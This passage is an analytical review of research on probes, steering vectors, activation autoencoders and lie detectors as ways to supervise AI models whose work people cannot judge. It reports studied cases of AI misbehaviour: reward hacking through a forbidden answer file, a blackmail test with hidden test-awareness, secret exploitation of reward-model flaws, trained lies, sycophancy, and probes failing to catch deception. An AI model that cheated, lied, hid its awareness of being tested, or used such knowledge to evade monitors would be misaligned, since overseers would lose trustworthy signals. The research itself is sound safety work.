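Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures only because they had the correct labels. Someone using the same methods on work that nobody can judge would see confident scores whether those scores tracked truth or politics. The loss would not reveal the difference, since a probe for the wrong concept can have a loss of zero. A good result on school mathematics would not reveal it either, because the probes did well on the original problems and badly once the professor's opinion appeared. The paper gives the example of a system that looks for AIs breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. If the system did not work, its developers might not find out until after the harm had occurred.

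The reported scores are also somewhat better than a developer could count on. For each unsupervised probe, the researchers labeled as "true" whichever end of the direction gave the higher AUROC. They used the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. A developer could choose the layer using an easy task with known answers, but choosing the "true" end would require either a few correct labels from the hard task or something like the combined-statement test.

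*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same problem for easy-to-hard transfer. To check that an easy task is a good substitute for a hard one, developers need a better way to evaluate the hard task. If they had a reliable way to do that, they would need the substitute much less.

Developers can still test for particular failures by adding a known distraction to the data, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice, and checking whether the probe follows it. A probe that passes could still follow something nobody thought to test, and Canavan and colleagues warn that this applies to their own datasets too.

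### What the designer still has to choose

Fitting a signal without labels removes the advantage that the reviewers' 20 mistakes gave to "a reviewer would accept this" in the example of a thousand claims. The blog experiment shows that this gain can matter in practice, since training on labels from people who were barely better than chance would have wasted what the model knew.

But the consistency conditions do not distinguish what is true from what a human reviewer would accept. A reviewer who accepts a claim rejects its negation, so both variables satisfy the conditions. The human simulator in the vault does too, because the person it imitates would not believe that the diamond is both there and missing. The outcome then depends on which variable is more prominent, and the designer can easily affect this without noticing. Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to interpret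 TruthfulQA questions literally made the unsupervised probes more accurate. The prompts with and without this instruction were both reasonable, and a designer without an answer key would have had no principled way to choose between them.

Human judgement also enters through the model itself. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that internal coherence maximization, bootstrapping and debate between models all seek the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. The search uses no labels, but the paper classes the full training process as semi-supervised. A model that learned from human writing will assign fairly high probability to some human errors. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that in computer vision, people supervise "unlabelled" learning by choosing the data and learning objective. Wen and colleagues expect people will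 still have to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

So the designer still has to decide which of several consistent variables counts as truth. A few correct labels might settle the choice, as in the example of a thousand claims, but the reviewers could not supply them. For the blog posts, the authors supplied the labels.

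## What steering directions and written labels are checked against

Instead of using a probe to score each answer, a developer could add or delete a steering direction during training and check whether the resulting model behaves better, or use a description of what the model represents to decide what it should learn. Neither method has to start with reviewers marking the model's work as good or bad. But someone still has to judge whether the new behaviour is honest or the description is true, and they could be wrong in the same cases as the reviewers.

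### Building a direction for a trait

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering directions for character traits, in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is a difference of means between answers to prompts that encourage the trait and those that discourage it. Each layer gives a different vector, and the researchers keep the one with the strongest steering effect, so they need to measure how strongly the trait shows in the steered answers.

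Preventative steering adds such a vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If fitting cruel answers would move the model's activations three units along the vector for "evil", the developer can supply those three units instead. The model then does not pick up the personality change that the data would otherwise teach. Developers do not commonly use the method in production, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

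Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), instead deletes an unwanted direction from the model's activations at chosen layers throughout fine-tuning. If that direction is the first axis, an activation of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) lists this among the methods for preventing unwanted generalization, in which a model trained on a narrow task learns broader behaviors that nobody intended.

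Both methods work only if the vector represents the trait it is labelled with. Suppose the vector labelled "evil" actually represents the way villains talk. Adding it during training would remove the pressure to learn to talk like a villain, but the model could still learn to give harmful advice in a friendly tone. A judge who recognized evil by its tone would wrongly count this as a success.

### What makes a direction "honesty"

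Language models can write the contrasting examples, which lets researchers build directions in bulk. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of a study published in *Science* in February 2026, needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They fit a flexible predictor f to the activations at each layer and compute

M = average of ∇f(z) ∇f(z)ᵀ

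where ∇f(z) is the direction in which a small change to the activation z most increases the prediction. The top eigenvector of M is the direction that matters most across all the examples, and adding it at every layer steers the model. UC San Diego reports that the published study covered 512 concepts in five classes. GPT-4o generated both the concepts and the training data.

The resulting detectors can do better than GPT-4o itself. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the best detector built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 93.8% accurate, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o when asked directly. But the detector was trained on about 12,000 labelled examples from the same benchmark. On another benchmark of this kind, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points (68.4% to 66.9%).

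Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from about two million model-written stories. The only human input for each pair was a one-sentence description. One pair contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, and its description defines the difference as "whether one actually solves the problem or just appears to". These labels are easy to get right because the writer of a story can decide that a character is cheating. A real proof has no narrator to state whether it cheats, and a direction fitted on stories might represent "this text describes someone cheating" instead of "this work is a cheat".

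The directions separated the two kinds of story almost perfectly, even when the fitting and test stories were written by different models. The researchers then searched real conversations and web pages for each concept, and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, check whether the marked words in the highest-scoring texts clearly expressed it. Every concept had at least one confirmed example, and nearly all had at least 16. Specialized code and adversarial safety behaviours had the fewest. Because gpt-oss-120b checked only the highest-scoring texts, this check does not measure how many cases a direction misses.

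For steering, gpt-oss-120b also wrote the test prompts and scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, on relevance and on fluency. At the best settings, the combined score averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 across three models. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 would get a combined score of 1.2. The directions clearly change what the models write, but a language model judged whether each change was the intended one.

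Benchmarks can also supply this judgement. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered the model with an honesty vector taken from the original model. One variant of steering raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above the original, but left 24.2% of answers misaligned. These results could fit a good honesty direction, since honesty is only one part of alignment, but they could also fit a direction for whatever raises MASK scores.

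### What a causal effect adds

Advocates of steering can reply that steering is an experiment, whereas a probe only finds a correlation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a case in which intervention works well. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered "Austin", and a map of its internal features suggested that it had first represented "Texas". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If their interpretation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento.

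A steering experiment like this one rules out some variables that a probe could detect in place of the intended one. If a variable correlates with honesty but doesn't affect the model's output, a probe for it would look accurate, but steering along it would have no effect. The experiment was also convincing because it tested a precise prediction that anyone could check. For an honesty direction, the prediction is that steering makes the model's answers more honest. When the answer is a proof that nobody can follow, checking that prediction requires the judgement the supervisor lacks.

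Steering also cannot rule out that a direction represents a stand-in for the intended concept, such as "sounds candid to a reviewer" instead of candour, because steering with the stand-in can change behaviour too. Steering is better evidence than correlation that the model uses a direction, but when people can't judge the work, it is not much better evidence of what the direction means.

### Labelling features automatically

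In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the labelling of single neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied the method to sparse autoencoder features. A label's score measures how well it predicts the neuron's or feature's activity on other text. Šekrst and Geld point out, as the OpenAI researchers did, that this test cannot distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely accompanies it, so a label that scores well may fail on different data.

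Suppose a feature activates whenever an argument contains a gap. If the labelling model can spot only obvious gaps, it might label the feature "careless writing". This label would predict the feature's activity well on student essays but badly on expert proofs with subtle gaps. Unlike the earlier stand-ins, the feature would track the intended concept, and only its label would be wrong. A developer looking for a feature that detects gaps could therefore discard this one because of its label.

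Goodfire wants to use such labels inside training. In its pirate-speak example, the researchers estimated how much training on a passage would change each feature. They took the inner product of the feature's vector with the gradient, weighted it by how active the feature was, and averaged over the passage. The passage strengthened features for mathematics and pirate-speak, but also ones labelled as encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So". Goodfire suggests that a model with a written constitution could eventually use these labels to decide what each example should teach. An inaccurate label would then change what the model learned, perhaps without any person having read the label.

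### Describing an activation in words

Natural language autoencoders skip the list of features and describe each activation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out how Anthropic trains one:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and summarizes what a language model must be "thinking about" where each passage stops.
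2. One copy of the model under study, the verbalizer, learns to produce these summaries from the model's activations. A second copy, the reconstructor, learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. The two copies then train together without summaries, to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between each activation h and its reconstruction ĥ.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's error to the error from always predicting the average activation. If those errors are 0.3 and 1, the fraction is 0.7. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its original writing style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's summaries introduce unknown biases, so even this method starts with another model's guesses about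 what the activations contain.

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In an example transcript, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the verbalizer described it as thinking that the scenario seemed constructed to manipulate it.

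The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and had a grader model assess their descriptions. A response counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model recognized a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. On real coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

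Nobody can directly observe whether the model thought it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect whether it did. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. On six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they steered the model towards a direction for evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They conclude that the method detects unspoken awareness, but warn that the percentages are useful only for comparison. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested.

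Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that this state must be a belief about being tested. A state for "this prompt looks artificial" would also be stronger in evaluations and weaker after prompts are rewritten to be more realistic. The steering result is some evidence against this alternative, because the researchers built the steering direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. But the direction might represent only the topic of testing, and the verbalizer would then describe that topic.

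### Whether a good reconstruction guarantees a true description

The loss does not require descriptions to be true, so a description can be false even when the reconstruction is good. In early runs that skipped Claude's summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The summaries and the penalty keep the descriptions readable, but not necessarily true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A model that saw only an autoencoder's description picked the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the descriptions' claims. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the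 description offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These wrong names still convey that the text reveals someone's real name, and two of them resemble the right surname. Such details could plausibly help a reconstructor.

Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study. When Lek and colleagues trained three new autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. An unsupported claim can still be true, since a description might correctly report something the model inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their autoencoders as reconstruction improved.

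Training can also fail to reward a true and informative description. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of right and left is zero, as is the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess and its expected error stay the same. Lek and colleagues propose a different objective that rewards this sort of information. In their tests it slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but it could still reward false ones.

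The reconstructor is also not much use for detecting false claims in a description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better matched the actual activation. It ranked the right description above one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it ranked the original higher only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This second test used 35 cases and had a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with guessing. The test also assumed that the verbalizer's own descriptions were true, and the findings of Lek and colleagues suggest that many weren't.

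Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to be used to check individual claims. They recommend reading descriptions for general themes, which are more often right than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. These recommendations are based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and may not apply to claims about what the model is thinking.

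Reading the descriptions for themes has led researchers to discoveries they could confirm. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found confirmation in examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

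### Whose knowledge the description contains

The verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that a description may reflect this knowledge instead of the knowledge of the model it describes. They tested two older methods, one that inserts an activation into an ordinary model's prompt and one that first trains the model to answer questions about activations.

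On a common benchmark of factual questions, the trained method was right 64% of the time with a Llama model. The same model was also right 64% of the time when given the original text instead of activations, so the benchmark could not show that the method had read anything beyond the text.

Li and colleagues then invented people and trained one model on their biographies. A second model, which had not been trained on the biographies, answered questions from the first model's activations. When the facts matched what the names would suggest, the trained method got 72% of home countries right. It got 3% right when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and none when they made up the names and facts entirely. They also reversed the roles, training only the second model on the biographies and leaving the facts out of the first model's training. The trained method still answered 12%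 to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

*Activation Oracles* is a partial reply. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, here on about a million examples covering several kinds of task. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested oracles on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle was made from a copy of the model before this fine-tuning, so it had not learned which word was secret, and the word did not appear in the text. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that reads internals did so only 4% of the time. Its correct answers must have come from the activations, which shows that a verbalizer can report something only the other model has learned.

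Anthropic's own test of hidden motives is harder to interpret. Auditors investigated a version of Claude that had learned from fictional research papers about flaws in reward models and secretly exploited those flaws. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes mentioned the fictional research, although the text used to train the autoencoder never did. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so these mentions could have come from what it had already learned rather than from the activations. However, an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the descriptions depended at least partly on the activations.

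*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that oracles can also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. Anyone with the original text could answer from it without looking inside the model. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) looked for ways to tell when an oracle is right. On the secret-word task, the best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one. This method works only if the auditor's list includes the answer.

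### Concepts without a word

All the methods in this section have trouble with concepts that people have not named. Making a persona vector starts with a description of the trait, and Scherbakov and colleagues' method requires a sentence for each pair of concepts. A sparse autoencoder can find an unnamed feature, but a labelling model will probably give it the nearest familiar name, and that name could pass a test on familiar text.

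A natural language autoencoder can combine words freely, which might be enough to describe some new concepts. But its penalty discourages unusual language, and its reconstructions miss between 20% and 40% of the variation in the activations. Some of this missing variation may be unimportant, and some may be information the verbalizer cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods could detect it in the activations.

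People can sometimes learn a new concept from a model, as researchers have tried to do with the game-playing program AlphaZero, and then name it. Until they do, a description of the concept may mislead without containing an obvious mistake. For example, years of training on people's approval might give a model a motive that combines helping people with pleasing them and that has no ordinary name. A verbalizer might label this motive "helpful" or "eager to please", and the choice could depend as much on the summaries the verbalizer first learned from as on the activation.

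## Whether a motive can be read where the work cannot be judged

A supervisor who cannot follow a proof might still find out whether the model that wrote it was trying to mislead anyone. This is the strongest case for training on internal signals, because nobody has to judge the proof. The argument has four steps:

1. A motive such as intent to deceive is one variable inside the model, the same on easy tasks and hard ones.
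2. Researchers can label examples of it by setting the conditions, for instance by telling the model to lie. They don't have to grade the work.
3. A probe fitted on those examples reads that variable.
4. So the probe also reads it when the model produces work that nobody can grade.

This argument has an advantage over the similar one for truth, because intent does not necessarily get harder to compute as the work gets harder. A truth probe works on a hard claim only if the model has already worked out the answer, and Poulis and colleagues found that such probes fail when a claim takes several steps to judge. But a model that plants a flaw in a proof has to know that it is planting one, whether the proof is three lines or 300 pages long. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, add that the most dangerous misaligned models may need to be aware of their goal in many contexts in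 order to pursue a coherent strategy without getting caught.

Researchers have for several years labelled lies by the conditions under which they were told. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to lie about factual questions, asked it a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and fitted a logistic regression to its replies. The detector did not use activations, and its user did not need to know whether a new claim was true. It also worked on other models, models fine-tuned to lie, and lies that arose in scenarios such as sales.

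### A forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the number puzzle Countdown. The model read the available numbers from one file. They put the target in a second file and instructed the model in the prompt not to open it. The prompt included only a range for the target, and the target was always the lowest number in that range. The model could earn the full reward either by opening the forbidden file or by learning the pattern. A correct solution on attempt n earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, so each wrong guess reduced the reward slightly.

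To fit a probe, the researchers sorted the untrained model's tool calls, such as requests to open a file, into permitted and forbidden ones, which did not require checking any arithmetic. During training, they took the highest probe score in each run, compared it with the scores of the other runs on the same problem, and subtracted a multiple of the difference from the reward.

Under the ordinary reward, the share of runs that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the penalty, it fell almost to zero in about the same time. By the end, the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. A penalty along a random direction did not help. Discarding the runs that opened the file worked in only one of three attempts.

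The researchers then gave the models chess puzzles, with the best move stored in another forbidden file. They had not trained any of them on chess. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% of the puzzles without it. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file in 99% of episodes. The models trained with an internal penalty opened it in at most 0.4% of episodes and solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles without it.

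The researchers could have fitted the same probe and counted the same forbidden calls even if the puzzles had been too hard for any person. But the labels came from a record of which files the model opened, and such a record would have been enough to detect the cheating without a probe. So the experiment does not show that a probe can find a bad motive that leaves no trace in the model's actions.

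It is also unclear whether the probe detects a motive or something narrower, such as the name of the forbidden file. The researchers fitted a second direction on synthetic examples of correct and cheating solutions to programming tasks, and it also suppressed the cheating on Countdown. This is better evidence, because the second direction probably represents something broader, such as taking a shortcut or ignoring an instruction. The chess result is further evidence that the training had a broad effect, but it measures how the trained models behaved, not whether the probe could still recognise cheating in chess.

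Finally, the "honest" Countdown solutions could depend on the accidental pattern in the targets. Nobody had forbidden this, so there was no reason for the probe to penalise it. A developer who wanted the model to learn arithmetic without relying on the pattern would have had to notice it and add a rule against using it.

### A sincere model with a different idea of helping

Suppose a government asks a model to reorganise its hospitals, and the plan is too complicated for anyone to evaluate. The model's goal is to help, and it hides nothing, but training has led it to count people as helped when they say they are satisfied. On small tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet, people are satisfied only when the model has done what they needed, so nobody has noticed the difference between satisfying people and helping them. The hospital plan shortens waiting times for minor complaints by cutting screening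 for diseases that cause no symptoms for years.

A deception probe would correctly give this plan a low score. A probe for "wants to help" would give it a high score, because the model's goal does match its own concept of helping. Even if every step of the argument about deception is correct, training on these readings would not prevent the harm.

Setting the conditions does not solve this problem. To label examples, a researcher would need cases in which the model acts on its mistaken idea of helping and cases in which it acts on the right one. A researcher who knew how the two ideas differed could construct these cases, but would already have found the model's mistake. The forbidden file case was easier because the researchers wrote the rule and could see when the model broke it.

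A supporter of the motive argument could reply that a sincere model will answer questions. If the supervisor asks what happens to cancer patients under the plan, and a reliable probe finds no deception in the answer, the supervisor learns what the model expects to happen. This would help a lot, because asking about a plan is much easier than evaluating it. But someone still has to think to ask about screening, and people have to be able to understand the important effects when the model describes them. A supervisor also cannot simply ask the model whether its goals are wrong. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest.

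### Expression and reliance

It matters what the model based the hospital plan on, which Fel and colleagues call reliance. This differs from expression, the mere presence of a concept. A model has to represent harmfulness to recognise and refuse a harmful request, and it has to represent deception to screen emails for fraud. A probe that detects only the presence of "deception" could therefore penalise a model for noticing that someone else's email is deceptive.

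Reliance is closer to what people usually mean by a motive. Someone reading a job application can see that it mentions the applicant's gender, but cannot tell from the text whether the model's score depended on it. To measure this, Fel and colleagues divide the network at a chosen layer. The part below produces the activation z, and the part above turns z into a score s(z), such as the score for "waterbird". If v is the direction for an unwanted concept, the simplest measure of reliance is

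ν(z, v) = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩

This is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along v. The training penalty is the average of its square:

loss = task loss + λ · E[ν(z, v)²]

Squaring stops positive and negative dependence from cancelling out. For example, suppose s(z) = 3z₁ + 2z₂ and z₂ represents the unwanted concept. The score changes by 2 for each unit of z₂, so the penalty is 2² = 4. Training can bring the penalty to zero by changing the 2 to 0. The model can then still represent the concept in z₂ without using it in this score.

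Another measure multiplies the gradient by how far the activation already extends along v:

ν(z, v) = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ · ⟨z, v⟩

If z₂ is 0.5, this gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. Training can now also reduce the penalty by making z₂ zero, which removes the concept from that direction. A third measure replaces an example's coordinate along v with another example's and records how much the score changes.

None of these formulas uses the right answer to the task, but they do depend on v. If v is the wrong direction, the penalty will make the model ignore the wrong thing.

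### Birds, backgrounds and chest drains

In the test on bird images, two concepts again fit the labels equally well. Fel and colleagues trained a vision model to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using 2,066 images in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so training on these labels did not favor using the bird over the background.

The researchers took 64 other birds and put each on both backgrounds. They averaged the difference between the paired activations to get a direction for the background, without using bird labels. They then penalised reliance on that direction. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 51.6% with ordinary training to between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties applied at the last layer.

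This is good evidence that a signal from a model's internals can sometimes do better than the labels. The labels fitted both concepts equally well, and the penalty made the model use the intended one. But the extra information came from people, who knew the background was irrelevant and could change it without changing the bird.

A supervisor could try something similar with a claim that nobody can check. For example, the supervisor could add a professor's opinion to a mathematics problem, or change the opinion, without knowing the answer. The difference in activations between the versions would give a direction for the professor's view, and a penalty could stop the model from relying on it. This would address one of the distractions that misled the probes in the study by Canavan and colleagues. The model might still predict what the professor would accept when nobody had stated an opinion.

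Fel and colleagues also tried to find the unwanted concepts automatically. They trained a classifier to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. In the training images, every patient with the condition had a chest drain, which treats it, and no other patient did. The classifier scored only 33.3% on its worst group. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 rate how likely each feature from a sparse autoencoder was to be irrelevant to the diagnosis. It picked out drains, electrode leads, text and image borders. When the researchers penalised the classifier for relying on directions built from these features, its worst-group score matched, and in several cases exceeded, the 56.0% it reached when trained on balanced data.

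Nobody told Claude which images contained drains, but it could still identify the shortcut because doctors already know that a drain is not the disease. A judge might have no such knowledge about work that no person understands.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Fel and colleagues studied a case in which neither people nor models could find the problem in a language model's training data. Preference training on pairs of answers made the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model more sycophantic, although a judge model classified fewer than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones. A 32-billion-parameter model had written the preferred answers, and a much smaller, less sycophantic model had written the rejected ones. One hypothesis is that OLMo 3 learned from the contrast between these two models.

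The researchers measured sycophancy by asking the model multiple-choice questions and then challenging its replies, for instance with "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." They scored it by the share of replies it changed. To get a direction, they compared conversations where the model changed its answer with those where it didn't. One set of conversations included only questions that the model had first answered correctly. It changed the right answer in 2,217 of these conversations and kept it in 2,489.

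They then penalised reliance on this direction when the model compared the preferred and rejected answers. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept the gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data, changing the reward and adding instructions to the training prompts did little better than lowering the learning rate, which reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less.

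Steering with one version of the direction could move the share of changed answers anywhere from 90% to 0%, whereas a random direction lowered it only to 43%. But when a model described the text that most activated this direction, it mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries. The direction clearly influences whether the model gives in, but there is less evidence that it represents a wish to please the user.

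All of these tests had answers that people could check, though some of the measurements did not need them:

| Test | How researchers found the direction | What they could measure without knowing the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | The same birds on two backgrounds | Whether the score changed with the background |
| X-rays | Drain labels, or a model's ratings of features | Whether the score changed with a drain |
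| Sycophancy | Conversations in which the model kept or abandoned a correct answer | How often it changed its answer, but not whether the change was justified |
| Countdown and chess | Permitted and forbidden tool calls, or examples of cheating on programming tasks | Whether it opened the file, but not whether it solved the puzzle |

### Why a simpler method failed on sycophancy

*One Bias After Another* (March 2026) reached a less encouraging result on sycophancy. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues studied five reward models. For each bias, they took the difference between the mean activations for two kinds of answer and removed that direction from the final activation before the model computed its reward.

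To test for length bias, they compared short correct solutions to mathematics problems with longer rewrites of the same solutions. One recent reward model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56.2% when it was long. Removing the length direction raised the figure for long solutions to 75.5% and left the figure for short ones almost unchanged. The same method also removed the opposite bias from an older reward model.

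Removing directions for the position of an answer in a list worked less consistently. On one set of mathematics questions, it reduced the spread in the older model's accuracy across positions from 27.7 percentage points to 4.3, but had no significant effect on one of the newer models.

For sycophancy, the method removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind. The researchers added a user's suggested answer to each question. On a broad set of exam questions, one reward model accepted a wrong suggestion 50.0% of the time when it would otherwise have chosen correctly, and removing the direction lowered this to 36.2%. But the share of its mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed also fell, from 82.6% to 37.2%. On mathematics questions, removing the direction increased the same model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. The researchers conclude that agreement with the user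 lies along the same direction as information the reward model needs.

The choice of examples could explain part of the contrast with Fel and colleagues. The reward-model study compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that did not, whether or not the user was right, so a direction fitted to them represents agreement. In the 4,706 conversations that Fel and colleagues used, giving in always meant abandoning a correct answer.

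The interventions differed too. Fein and colleagues deleted a direction at the end of a finished network, so it could not adapt. Fel and colleagues added a penalty in the middle of the network during training and left the model free to represent the concept. The two studies also measured different things. Fel and colleagues' sycophancy score counts changed answers, and neither it nor their six benchmarks show whether the model would still accept a justified correction. Their method might therefore have some of the same side effect. Since the studies also used different kinds of model, the results do not establish which difference matters most.

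Sycophancy is harder than length for a more basic reason. A researcher can make a proof longer without knowing whether it is valid, but agreeing with a user is a mistake only if the user is wrong or if the model agreed because of who made the claim rather than the evidence. Vennemeyer and colleagues could sort the cases only because they knew the answers to their sums.

Fel and colleagues show how to make a penalty conditional. They trained an image classifier to recognise a breed of dog by its tongue when the tongue was visible and by its ears otherwise, using features inside the model to decide which rule applied. A similar penalty could train a chatbot to ignore the user's opinion only when the user is wrong. But it would need to detect from the model's internals that the user is wrong, which on hard questions raises the original problem of reading truth.

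### From instructed lies to trained ones

The motive argument is easiest to test with deception, because researchers can instruct a model to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes on activations from models told to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on situations such as concealing insider trading. They reported that a probe flagged at least 96% of deceptive answers and 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code had set the alarm threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe flagged 73.2% of deceptive answers.

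*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested such detectors on a wider range of lies, some prompted and some produced by fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that both the linear probes and the method based on unrelated questions performed close to chance in many settings.

One possible explanation is that the fine-tuned models were not lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it or learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed what they believed. One group believed the user was female. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, a model in this group used feminine word endings, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The beliefs often carried over to situations outside the training data. On held-out questions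 where gender mattered, the models built on the newer of two base models acted on the trained belief 78% of the time.

The researchers fitted each detector anew for every model. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is guessing. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on instructed lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies | AUROC on instructed lies | AUROC on trained lies |
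|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes' AUROCs fell less than their balanced accuracies, so the probes still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the thresholds that suited ordinary conversation no longer separated the two. A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates its ability, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

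To find out why the detectors failed, Cooney and colleagues gave the instructions describing the hidden belief about gender to models that had not been trained on it. The first probe and the unrelated-questions detector did poorly on these models too, so training cannot fully explain their failure. These two detectors seem not to have learned to recognise this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the untrained models, so fine-tuning probably did cause its later drop.

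The evidence from instructed lies is more encouraging. Across 31 models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which fits the idea that capable models represent lying more clearly. But the trend might not extend to trained lies, which the researchers tested only on two closely related base models.

A lie detector can also work without detecting intent. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. A model could meet this definition just because training rewarded false statements.

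In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. Training rewarded the model for saying that it did, even without a proof, much as a developer might reward a claim that a program has no bugs. Some models came to give this answer almost every time. A probe fitted before the training still ranked conclusions that followed above those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its original cutoff misclassified most of the conclusions that did not follow. This is encouraging for reading what a model knows when its output is wrong. It does not show that the model wanted to mislead anyone, and a deception probe that looked for such a motive might find nothing.

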